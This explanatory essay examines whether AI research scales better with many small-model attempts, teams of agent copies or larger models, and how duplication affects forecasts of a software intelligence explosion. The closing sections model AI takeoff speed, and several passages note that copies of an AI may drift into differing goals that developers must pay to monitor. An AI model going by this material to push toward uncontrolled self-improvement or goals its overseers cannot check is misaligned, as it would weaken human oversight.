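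Meyerson and colleagues used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes just over a million moves, and their system made all of them without an error. They found that relatively small models were good enough.

The puzzle suits the method unusually well because its solution follows a known rule and the researchers divided the task into steps in advance. In research, choosing the steps is often the hardest part. Voting also works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gets a step right 40 per cent of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60 per cent, voting with k = 3 lowers its chance of getting the step right to 23 per cent.

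Real agents can sometimes notice and fix their own errors, so they fall somewhere between the two versions of the example. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats error detection and recovery as the main influence on how long an agent can work reliably. It reports that, across 2,518 recorded runs, agents rarely caught their own errors and often failed to recover from a first mistake.

### Many small attempts against one large one

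On the same computing budget, a small model can make m attempts for every one by a model that uses m times as much computing per attempt. If a checker can identify any correct answer, the small model solves a given problem with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m, where q is its chance of success on one attempt. For m = 10, the small model needs a 6.7 per cent chance per attempt to match a large model that succeeds half the time.

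In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct, and adjusted for the computing each model used to produce its answers. The small model always solved more on two sets of mathematical word problems, and it also did better on competition problems requiring formal proofs. The large model was almost always better on competitive programming.

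Repetition stops working when a model is too weak for the task. The Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts. Yet the 160-million-parameter Pythia reached the right answer to 57 per cent of the harder word problems at least once. Some of these successes were probably lucky guesses, since a word problem has a short final answer and the reasoning wasn't checked. A program that passes a set of tests is much harder to guess.

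Brown and colleagues also compared prices on a test of fixing faults in real software. Five attempts by a DeepSeek model fixed 29.6 per cent of the faults for $10.80 in total, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7 per cent for $51.

These comparisons leave out the computing used for training. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) includes it in a comparison of a small Google model with one about 14 times larger on competition mathematics. The larger model takes 14 times as much computing both to train and to run. If the computing saved by choosing the small model is used to run it more, the number of extra attempts it can make depends on how heavily the models are used. If the larger model would produce only 0.16 tokens of output for each token of training text, the small model can produce about 258 times as much output on the same total computing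 budget. If the larger model would produce 22 tokens for each one, the small model can produce only about 16 times as much, because most of the larger model's computing goes into running it rather than training it.

Giving the small model extra attempts generally worked better on easy and medium questions, especially when the models got little use. The larger model did better on the hardest questions, and often when the models got heavy use. Snell and colleagues sorted questions by how often the small model could answer them, so its q was close to zero on the hardest ones. They did not count the computing needed to measure difficulty, which makes the small model look somewhat better than it should. A laboratory that ran AI researchers continuously for years might count as heavy use, which would give its developer more reason to train a larger model.

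### Finding the right answer among the attempts

A correct attempt is useful only if someone can tell which one it is. A computer can automatically test a program or check a formal proof, but it cannot check the answer to an ordinary word problem unless someone already knows the answer. On the harder word problems, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced at least one correct answer to 82.9 per cent of questions in 100 attempts and 98.4 per cent in 10,000. When Brown and colleagues chose an answer by majority vote or with a model as a judge, the same hundredfold increase in computing raised accuracy only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

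Later work on AI agents found the same problem. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested models on tasks done by typing commands into a computer, such as repairing a program or configuring a server. It compared small models with 9 billion parameters, including Tmax-9B, with GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion of them for each token. The middle row below combines the results of each model's attempts with how well it picked out its own successes.

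| Share of 100 tasks solved | Tmax-9B | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 55% | 73% |
| Best of 32, as chosen by the same model | about 62% | about 87% |
| Any of 32 correct | 84% | 92% |

Judging by parameter count, 32 attempts by Tmax-9B use about seven times as much computing as one attempt by GLM-5.2, if all the attempts are equally long. When a perfect checker picks from the 32 attempts, Tmax-9B beats GLM-5.2's single attempt by 84 to 73 per cent. When Tmax-9B has to pick from its own attempts, it loses. The experiment doesn't show which model would win with a perfect checker at equal computing, when Tmax-9B would get only four or five attempts.

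If Tmax-9B had the same 55 per cent chance on every task, 32 attempts would solve almost all of them. It never solved 16 per cent of the tasks, so its chance on those must be close to zero. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to what repetition can achieve, because a model that always solves the same half of the tasks gains nothing from repetition.

A small model could make several attempts at a task and a large model could choose the best one. Suvarna and colleagues tested this with 32 attempts by another 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B. Choosing at random scored 42 per cent, letting Qwen choose scored 54 per cent and letting the larger GLM-5.2 choose scored 65 per cent. GLM-5.2 would have scored higher by attempting each task once itself. But the models choosing could only read a log of each attempt, and an agent that ran its own tests might have chosen better.

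Better checking makes extra attempts more valuable. *FineVerify* (2026) breaks a difficult search question into smaller ones and checks each candidate answer against them. Its accuracy rose from 49.5 per cent with one attempt to 70 per cent with 16, while the accuracy of simpler ways of choosing an answer levelled off. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) found that combining many unreliable checkers let smaller models match larger ones. A more capable checker isn't always worth the money. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that GPT-4o was clearly better than a 7-billion-parameter model at judging answers to hard problems, but barely better on the very hardest.

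AI research includes both kinds of work. An agent that tries to make a program run faster can measure the result in seconds. An agent that proposes a new way to train a large model may have to wait for an expensive experiment, and a small-scale test may mislead it. Many weak attempts will therefore do best on the first kind of problem, while better judgement about which ideas to test helps more on the second.

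### Steps that have to come in order

Even a perfect checker can't make parallel attempts useful for every problem. To predict the paths of three planets, for example, a computer usually calculates their positions a moment later, then uses those positions to calculate the next ones. A thousand computers can't calculate the thousandth set of positions until they have the 999th. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) that many problems are like this, including some in mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and decision-making. They define such problems using complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much computing a problem needs. Most specialists in that field believe some problems gain little from parallel computing, but nobody has proved it.

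The hypothesis counts against relying on thousands of short attempts, but it doesn't automatically favour a larger model. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, but even a small model can perform more steps in sequence by writing out a longer chain of reasoning. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps of their running-total task in one turn when it answered immediately, while R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100, so many short attempts would have been a poor substitute for one long chain of reasoning.

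Scaling laws could easily fail to show this difference. Kaplan and colleagues found that a wide model with 6 layers had a loss within 3 per cent of a narrower one with 48. If a problem needs many steps in sequence, two models with almost the same loss might differ greatly in how many of those steps they can do per token.

Longer reasoning also takes more time. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning used fewer tokens than parallel voting to reach the same accuracy on competition mathematics, but that voting could reach it up to 1.6 times faster. So even when both methods work, the better one depends on whether computing or time is scarcer.

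### Equal budgets on unsolved problems

All the experiments above used problems that someone had already solved. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI models on 68 of the most interesting. Bloom chose only conjectures whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human found it. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Five models each made one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

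OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Within an attempt, an agent could try many approaches and delegate work to further agents, so a weaker model could spend its $300 on many tries. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, costs about half as much per token as Astra, so it could use about twice as many tokens for the same money. It also had a reliable checker, but it still solved none of the 68.

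Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved one of the two conjectures in all six of its attempts and the other in all four, including repeats outside the official test. Each solution cost less than $300. These repeated successes are stronger evidence than one success on each problem would be. If the other models had been nearly as capable on these two problems, at least one of them would very probably have solved one. They may have had a small chance of success that hundreds of attempts would have revealed, but nobody reports having paid for that many.

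Astra solved five conjectures, up from two, when the same model was given more attempts and larger budgets. Spending rose from roughly $20,000 to more than $220,000, or about 11 times as much for 2.5 times as many solutions. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.4, though this figure is crude because some of the money went on conjectures that Astra had already solved. On 56 of the remaining 63 conjectures, 172 completed attempts produced no solution.

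Astra's 14 successful attempts covered only five conjectures. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought the six solutions of one conjecture used three distinct arguments, the four solutions of another also used three, and the two solutions of a third were essentially the same. Repeated attempts by one model therefore vary somewhat, but some duplicate others.

The requirement for a Lean proof may also have hidden some discoveries, since a model could find the right idea but run out of money before formalising it. An earlier AI solution to a different Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but a later formal version ran to 1.2 million lines because it had to include a proof of a known result that Lean's library lacked.

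The low scores soon understated what AI could do. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. Epoch AI lists no costs for these outside solutions, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from a more capable model or from more attempts.

The five models in the official test also differ in training data and methods, not just in size. Equal spending doesn't mean equal computing either, because prices include profit. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on mathematics but trails it on software engineering. If size alone explained the results, the same model would presumably lead on both. Astra may have solved the two conjectures because OpenAI trained it better for mathematics, in which case a smaller model with the same training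 might have solved them too.

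## Can copies of an AI work together better than the employees of a firm?

Copies of an AI that work as a team can share what they find, unlike copies that attempt a problem separately, and they may do so much better than employees. Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that a company staffed entirely by copies of one AI could grow far larger than a human company and stay efficient. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can.

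Large companies have advantages, such as being able to spread fixed costs over more output. Dai thinks companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, and that this is largely because people want different things. Employees keep useful information to themselves, and managers have to pay for monitoring. If all the workers were copies of an AI that wanted what the chief executive wanted, they could get the truth by asking one another. Dai sees no reason, as far as efficiency goes, why copies of one AI shouldn't run an entire economy. If he is right, the sublinear returns that economists find in firms are poor evidence about AI.

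### Why firms stop growing

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because using a market costs money. A buyer has to find a supplier, agree on a price and write a contract for each job, and a firm avoids this by hiring people and telling them what to do. Organising work inside the firm costs money too, so the firm grows until one more task would cost as much to organise internally as to buy from outside. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies this theory to AI in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He expects copies of an AI to communicate so easily that firms will become much larger, though he is only 25 per cent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

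Oliver Williamson, another economist, modelled one of the internal costs in 1967. Instructions lose something at every layer of a hierarchy, because subordinates misunderstand them or have aims of their own. Suppose every manager has s subordinates, and each layer carries out a fraction f of what the layer above intended. With n layers below the top, the company has N = s^n workers at the bottom, and its useful output is proportional to (fs)^n. In terms of the size exponent, that is N^α with

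α = 1 + ln f / ln s

If each manager has seven subordinates, α is 0.82 when f is 0.7 and 0.95 when f is 0.9. It reaches 1 if every layer does exactly what the layer above intended.

In this model, perfect loyalty and understanding can raise α to at most 1. A company of copies would need some other benefit of size, such as less duplicated research, to raise it above 1. A large company of copies might still make fewer discoveries per dollar than a small one because of cost spreading.

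### Loyal workers can still coordinate badly

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found the argument compelling, but he doubted that conflicting aims were the main problem. In the comments on Dai's post, he recalled that his aims hadn't conflicted with those of the large companies where he had worked, but their plans had been too big and complicated for him to understand easily. Copies of an AI with a single goal might have the same difficulty, since explaining the whole plan to every copy could take a lot of effort.

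Dai replied with an arrangement Hanson had described, in which each division operates like a separate company and a chief executive steps in only on the rare occasions when coordinating them would bring a gain. Dai thought fully loyal workers would remove the obstacles this arrangement meets in human companies, so a merged company should do at least as well as its parts would separately.

Shah then pointed out that separate companies get tested against each other, while the divisions of one company survive or fail together. Dai answered that the owner could keep separate accounts and close a division that lost money. Shah thought this was a good point but said it might not work if each division became the only supplier in its field, because the owner would have nothing to compare it with. By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicting aims were the larger problem. Dai remained somewhat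 unsure, because Hanson had written that people with identical values can still coordinate poorly, and Dai couldn't find where Hanson had listed the other causes.

Patel similarly worries that a single giant firm's internal plans could drift away from what customers want. He thinks profits and losses in a market provide a slower but less biased check. Some research can be checked without a market. A proof is valid or invalid regardless of who owns the laboratory, so a large AI project could catch errors in its proofs without any competitors. The worry applies more to deciding which problems are worth years of work, because nobody gets a clear answer quickly.

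### What copying changes

In *AGIs as collectives*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo made the related argument that a developer with one capable AI will want to run many copies, and that letting them share new knowledge will make them more productive. But he thought that if a developer trains the members of a group separately, each may end up with its own goals.

Good teamwork may also be hard to train. When a group receives a single score, the developer cannot easily tell which member earned it. An agent that starts to learn a useful skill may get in the others' way at first. This lowers the group's score, so the agent learns to stop.

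| Cost | Employees of a firm | Copies of one AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training newcomers | Months or years for each person | Almost nothing after the first copy |
| Divided loyalty | Monitoring, office politics, rivalry for promotion | Small, if the copies really share a goal |
| Dividing up the work | Managers' time | Still necessary |
| Merging results | Meetings, reviews, rewriting | Still necessary, though files and notes are quick to send |
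| Shared blind spots | Different backgrounds help somewhat | Probably worse |

The first row is the most certain. Patel notes that a company could copy its best engineer and also a whole team whose members already work well together. The second row depends on the copies having the same goal in practice, which running the same model doesn't guarantee. Two copies with different instructions, each trying to raise the score of its own program, may get in each other's way even though neither is disloyal.

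Merging results also causes problems for current agents. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) compared a single agent on machine-learning problems with a group whose agents explored separately and then combined their results, and with a team of specialists who handed work to each other before running it. The team of specialists failed more easily because several agents were writing the same code, but it was better suited to complicated redesigns when it had plenty of computing power.

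### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which one Claude Opus 4 agent directed several Claude Sonnet 4 agents. It scored 90 per cent higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's own test of research questions. But Anthropic reported that such teams typically used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times as many for single agents, so the team's advantage came partly from extra computing. The work was also mostly searching for information, which is easy to divide.

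Kim and colleagues (2025) compared teams of AI agents with a single agent in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, and tried to hold the amount of computing constant. On financial analysis, which splits naturally into parts, teams with a central coordinator did about 81 per cent better than the single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every type of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse.

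*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on problems closer to research, where a program scores each attempt but nobody knows the best possible answer. All the agents ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each run cost $20, or $40 for the processor task, whether it used a single agent, four separate agents or a team of four. Team members could see each other's programs and scores. Three times during the run, the whole team discarded its notes and conversations and restarted from its best program so far. The table gives the average of three runs.

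| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team of four with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest (thousands of points, higher is better) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Code for a simulated processor (cycles, lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Grid puzzle (points, higher is better) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Training a small language model (prediction error, lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

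Splitting the money between four separate agents helped on three tasks, but not on the one that most resembles AI research. The team did best on all four tasks, but much of its advantage may have come from the restarts. Agents attempted less as their conversations grew longer. On the contest problem, they began by changing about 100 lines at a time, but by the fourth dollar the single agent was changing only a few. On the processor task, single agents produced no new program in 532 of 763 turns, and in nearly all of those they said they could go no further.

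Tan and colleagues separated the two effects on the contest problem by restarting agents that had already stalled. One agent then improved its score by 4.5 per cent for $3.44, four separate agents by 7.0 per cent for $13.97, and the communicating team by 9.2 per cent for $15.32. The team gained about twice as much as the single agent for more than four times the money. The results varied widely between runs, and the groups started from different scores, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that a single agent with regular restarts would have done much better than the one in the table.

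### Adding agents for a fixed time

Trammell has proposed a more direct test of how well research divides among copies. Researchers would give groups of agents of increasing size the same problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group made in a fixed time. They could then see at what group size extra agents began to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raised that size. Nobody appears to have published exactly this test, but some experiments come close.

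*Agensh* (2026) is similar in form. Its agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol for six hours on five large software projects. The average share of tests that their software passed rose from 19.3 per cent with one agent to 20.7 per cent with eight, 26.5 per cent with 32 and 28.8 per cent with 128. On one of the projects, pandoc, the share rose from 33.9 per cent with one agent to 50.9 per cent with 128 and 55.1 per cent with 1,024.

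These percentages can't be turned directly into a size exponent, because the tests that remain are probably harder than the ones the agents pass first. Comparing how long groups of different sizes take to reach the same level mostly avoids this problem. On pandoc, eight agents first reached a 30 per cent pass rate at the 90-minute check, and 128 agents at the 30-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast, which corresponds to α of roughly 0.4. The checks were far apart, so the true value could be quite different. Building software to pass a set of tests is also easier to divide among agents than finding out something new.

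*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) reports an experiment on a problem closer to Trammell's. Ten thousand AI researchers had to find better ways to train language models. Lead researchers competed for computing by submitting grant proposals, and a human "mayor" set the budgets but assigned no tasks. One of their laboratories reported a method that reached the same quality with about 30 per cent less computing, but the laboratories that tested it disagreed on whether it worked. The experiment shows that a very large group can organise itself, but it had no smaller groups for comparison, so it can't be used to estimate α.

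*ENPIRE* (2026) reports that adding agents, each paired with a robot, greatly shortened the time needed to find a good way to control the robots. The agents copied and combined each other's successful methods without human help. But the speedup reflects both the additional agents and the additional robots.

Many agents may work best when split into teams. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared 100 copies of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model working alone, in teams of various sizes and as one group. Teams of an intermediate size did best. When agents worked alone, 20 of them achieved between 60 and 94 per cent of the improvement that about 100 did, so each further agent added little. Between ten and 20 agents, each extra agent raised the score by 1.27 per cent in teams and 0.64 per cent alone.

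An owner of 100 agents did better by dividing them than by running them as one team, which is the partition argument in practice. At equal cost, teams of ten Qwen agents eventually overtook GPT-5.6 Sol agents, although Qwen's cost was based on chip time and Sol's on token prices. Teamwork can therefore make a smaller model competitive on some tasks where a larger one would otherwise win.

### Two agents make the same improvement

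Copies can duplicate work even when they share their notes. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examines runs of CORAL, a system in which several agents choose their own experiments and record their findings where the others can read them. In one run, four agents running GPT-5.5 had to rewrite libexpat, a library that reads XML files, in assembly language.

Nearly three hours into the run, one agent, A, raised the best score from 7.10 to 8.42. Another agent, B, then began building on A's program, and both decided to add the same missing check for duplicate attributes. A submitted its version and scored 8.74. Two minutes later, B submitted a nearly identical version, with the same name for a new helper function, and got the same score. B had read the shared log at the start of its session, before A submitted, and had not checked it again.

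Both agents noticed the overlap, and B filed its own version as an independent confirmation. B then posted a note claiming the next feature so that the others would not build it. But A had last checked the notes before B posted the claim, and it built the same feature. Both agents scored 9.79. Within 13 minutes they had each made the same two improvements, so half of their work added nothing to the best score.

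The two agents duplicated work a second time because each knew what the other had finished but not what it was about to do. They also ranked the possible next steps in the same order, as one would expect of two copies looking at the same program. Both had tried to avoid the duplication, and neither was disloyal or secretive.

The shared notes did help on another task, building a compiler for the programming language Lua. An agent reread a note more than two hours old, found that the leading program lacked a feature the note described, and raised the best score from 88.46 to 89.01 by adding it. Two other agents then added the feature to their own programs, but neither beat that score.

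### Giving each agent a different job

Zhang and colleagues' solution was to put one agent, called the Advisor, in charge of choosing experiments. The Advisor reads a summary of what has worked so far and gives each of the other agents, called Workers, a specific experiment. The system stores all programs and scores outside the agents. A Worker starts every attempt with an empty conversation and sees only its assignment, its own program and the result of its last attempt.

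With the same number of tokens, this system scored 31.3 on the libexpat task, compared with 12.1 for CORAL. On the simulated-processor task that Tan and colleagues also used, it averaged 1,112 cycles, compared with 1,350 for CORAL. The Advisor, which managed the work, used less than 0.6 per cent of the tokens.

The two systems differ in several ways, so Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of the assignments alone. They saved their system's work at two points on each task and continued from each point with and without assignments. Without them, progress was 10 and 46 per cent lower on the processor task and 84 and 52 per cent lower on libexpat. In all three libexpat runs from one saved point, all three Workers at times independently built the same feature, so only a third of their work in those rounds was distinct.

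Giving every Worker access to everything also made the results worse. When Workers could read the full record and each other's programs, a long run on the processor task ended at 1,336 cycles, 224 worse than the normal system's average. This was a single run, but *AReaL-RSI* (2026) reports similar evidence from agents that wrote code for graphics chips. Agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles wrote code that ran in up to 27.5 per cent less time than independent agents' code, and up to 33.9 per cent less than the code of agents that only shared. Together, these figures imply that in at least one case, sharing alone produced code at least 10 per cent slower than independent work. Tan and colleagues suggest that although communication spreads improvements, it also makes agents' proposals more alike as soon as they read each other's full solutions.

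Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of Workers while keeping the total number of tokens fixed. On the processor task, one Worker got down to 1,109 cycles in 98 hours, and 15 Workers got down to 1,107 in about 15 hours. The larger group used tokens 6.6 times as fast and reached about the same result 6.6 times as fast, so the speedup was proportional to the rate of token use. This result probably overstates the benefit of adding Workers, because by the end all the groups may have been close to the best possible program. After using a quarter of the tokens, the 15 Workers had only got down to 1,325 cycles, while the single Worker had reached 1,151.

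The results on four software tasks were erratic. One, three and seven Workers each did best on at least one task, and 15 never did. On one task, translating a program for the Dart language into Haskell, the score was 14.8 with one Worker, 45.2 with three, 18.1 with seven and 38.1 with 15. Each score comes from a single run, so chance probably explains much of the variation. All the tasks had automatic scoring. The Advisor might be much less useful in research where nobody can tell for months whether an experiment was a good idea.

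### How alike are the copies?

An advisor can prevent two agents from building the same thing, but it can't assign an idea that neither it nor any other copy has thought of. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) studied how more than 70 language models answer open-ended requests and found that different models often gave very similar answers. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the answers described time as a river or a weaver.

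Different models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Rival AI projects may therefore be less independent than they seem, which weakens the case that many separate projects would explore more ideas than one large one.

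A standard formula in statistics shows why this matters for large groups. If n researchers each estimate something, such as how well a new training method will work, and their errors have a correlation of ρ with each other, the average of their estimates is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred copies are worth about nine independent researchers, and a thousand copies are worth fewer than ten. The formula applies to pooled judgements, not to work that the copies can divide. A thousand copies can still run a thousand different experiments, but they may all misjudge which ones are worth running.

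The agents in *Athanor* (2026) had this kind of weakness. Without human help, they took a language model that had only learned to predict text and trained it until it matched the finished version its developer had released. Over 500 computing jobs, they built on each other's progress. But they settled early on one recipe, mostly recombined known methods, and checked the format of their training data far more often than whether it was correct. There was no second team running a different model for comparison, so we can't tell how much these problems came from the agents being copies.

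### Can developers make the copies different?

Singer and Garzino Demo argue that developers should build groups of different AI systems instead of concentrating on one supremely capable model. They rely partly on Lu Hong and Scott Page's mathematical result that a varied group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals. The result assumes that whenever one solver gets stuck short of the best answer, some other solver can improve on it. A group of copies may not meet this assumption, because they could all get stuck in the same place. Singer and Garzino Demo add that asking a model to criticise its own work is only a partial remedy, because it reviews the work with the same gaps in its training that it had when producing it.

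Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to make agents differ. The easiest is to add randomness to each copy's choice of words, so that some copies try less likely ideas. A developer can also give copies different roles, such as economist and political scientist. Training models on different data or building them to different designs produces the deepest differences. They expect such groups to avoid the personal friction that makes varied human teams difficult to manage. But their case rests on human science and theoretical models, and they report no experiment in which a mixed group of AI systems beats copies of the best one on the same budget.

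Trammell agrees that the similarity of copies is a severe limitation today, but he doesn't expect it to last. Artificial neural networks are far easier to change than human brains, and he thinks further training, including training that continues while the agents work, should eventually make groups of AI systems more varied than human teams of the same size. If so, one large project could have the diversity of many small ones.

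This might bring back some of the costs that Dai expected to disappear. In a comment on his post, Dai discusses an earlier paper by Carl Shulman about organisations made up of digital copies of human brains. If such an organisation gives each job to a copy of the person who does it best, its workers will have different values and must negotiate. If it copies one person for every job, the workers will agree but be worse at most of them. Dai thinks AI can probably avoid this trade-off, because copies of one system could learn different specialities and keep the same goal. But a developer who changes how copies judge evidence or choose problems could also change what they want, and would have to pay for monitoring to find out whether that had happened.

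## How does the answer change the speed of an AI takeoff?

If copies of an AI repeat much of each other's work, a developer gains less by running more of them. This slows AI progress, but progress may still keep accelerating once AI does the research. Whether it does also depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. A standard economic model includes both effects, and many forecasts of takeoff speed use a version of it.

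### A model with two exponents

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to study economic growth. Forecasters apply it to AI software, which here means everything that improves AI apart from more computing, such as algorithms, training data and the tools that agents use. Let A be the quality of this software and R the amount of research that goes into it. In the model,

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

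As before, c only sets the units. The parallelisation exponent, λ, measures how much progress speeds up when more research happens at the same time. It works like the size exponent α but covers all the research in a field, so it already includes duplication between groups. With λ = 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes software improve 1.74 times as fast. The idea-difficulty exponent, β, measures how strongly progress slows as the easy discoveries run out. With β = 0.5, the same researchers improve software 71 per cent as fast once A has doubled.

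In this model, a field needs ever more researchers to keep improving at a steady rate. Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development all needed much more research to maintain the same rate of progress, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

AI could change this, because better software would itself supply more researchers. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. An improvement that halves the computing each AI researcher needs then lets the developer run twice as many. R rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to

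A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1. Eth and Davidson (2025) call this case a "software intelligence explosion" in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. The table assumes that β is 0.5 and that the first doubling takes six months.

| λ | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time to the model's limit |
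|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 7 years | No limit |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.81 | 28 months | 32 months |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.62 | 15.5 months | 15.6 months |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times better. In the middle row, growth accelerates even though returns to size are sublinear, because λ only has to exceed β, not 1. Evidence that large research efforts produce less per researcher therefore doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. Even in the top row, where growth slows, the software becomes about 1,000 times better in seven years.

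The last column gives a finite total time because each doubling is shorter than the one before by a constant factor. With λ = 0.8, the doublings take 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 and so on, which adds up to 5.3 times the length of the first doubling. With λ = 1.2, the total is 2.6 times. The model implies that A becomes infinite at the end of this time.

No real system can do this, because a fixed number of chips can perform only so many operations per second, and some calculations have to wait for the results of others. Any given intellectual task must also require some minimum amount of computing. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate how far software can improve before it reaches this limit. They assume that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes about 10^28 operations, while a human brain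 performs about 10^24 in 30 years of learning. Training could therefore become roughly 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. They then guess how much further software could improve beyond human learning, for example with better teaching material, which brings the total possible improvement to 6 to 16 factors of ten. In their model, r falls steadily as software approaches the limit, so growth accelerates at first and later slows down.

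### Measuring r without knowing λ

We can estimate r from past data without knowing how much researchers duplicated each other's work. If software and research effort both grew at steady rates, the growth in research effort must have exactly offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In the model, this means r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software doubled 1.2 times for every doubling of research effort, r is 1.2.

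When r comes from data in this way, λ no longer decides whether growth accelerates. Since β equals λ/r, the growth rate is proportional to A raised to the power

λ(1 − 1/r)

This power is positive whenever r is above 1, whatever the value of λ, but a higher λ makes growth accelerate more sharply. With r = 1.2, software has to double 20 times before its growth rate doubles if λ is 0.3, ten times if λ is 0.6, and five times if λ is 1.2. If r is below 1, a higher λ makes growth slow down more sharply.

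Heavy duplication doesn't make acceleration less likely. The data show how much progress the researchers made in total. If they made that much while wasting much of their effort on repeats, the difficulty of finding new ideas must have risen more slowly than it seemed to.

This reasoning assumes that AI copies duplicate work to the same extent as the human researchers in the data. Suppose past data give an r of 1.2 and λ was 0.6 for humans, so β is 0.5. If copies coordinate better and have a λ of 0.8, r rises to 1.6. If they think so much alike that their λ is only 0.4, r falls to 0.8 and growth slows down. Whether AI progress accelerates could therefore depend on whether copies work together better than human researchers do. We can't settle this with the rough exponent of 0.4 from agents building the pandoc software, because that work was not research.

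### Estimates from past AI progress

To estimate r, researchers usually measure how much less computing a system needs to reach a fixed score. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to run a system at a given accuracy fell to one-eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled every 15 months. Researchers then compare this gain with the growth in research effort. Ho and Whitfill, in a 2025 article for Epoch AI, measured effort by the number of people who had published papers in each field.

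Tadepalli compares the main estimates, including one from 2024 by Erdil and colleagues for computer chess. His own estimate, in the last row, is for the cost of running AI.

| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
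| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges also include values below 1, so the evidence only weakly favours some acceleration.

Davidson and Houlden's estimate shows how much judgement goes into these figures. They start from an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raise it to 4 for improvements made after a model's main training. They lower it to 3 because computing for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because some past gains came from trying ideas on larger hardware for the first time. Finally, they subtract 0.5 because returns will probably worsen by 2030. They explain each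 adjustment, but several are guesses, and the last alone lowers the estimate from 1.7 to 1.2.

Estimates of r may also be too high. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period and some software improvements only work well at large scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. If computing power stopped growing, researchers might find fewer such improvements. Counting authors can bias r in either direction, depending on how broadly one defines the field. Most estimates also measure the efficiency of training, whereas the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on the efficiency of running them.

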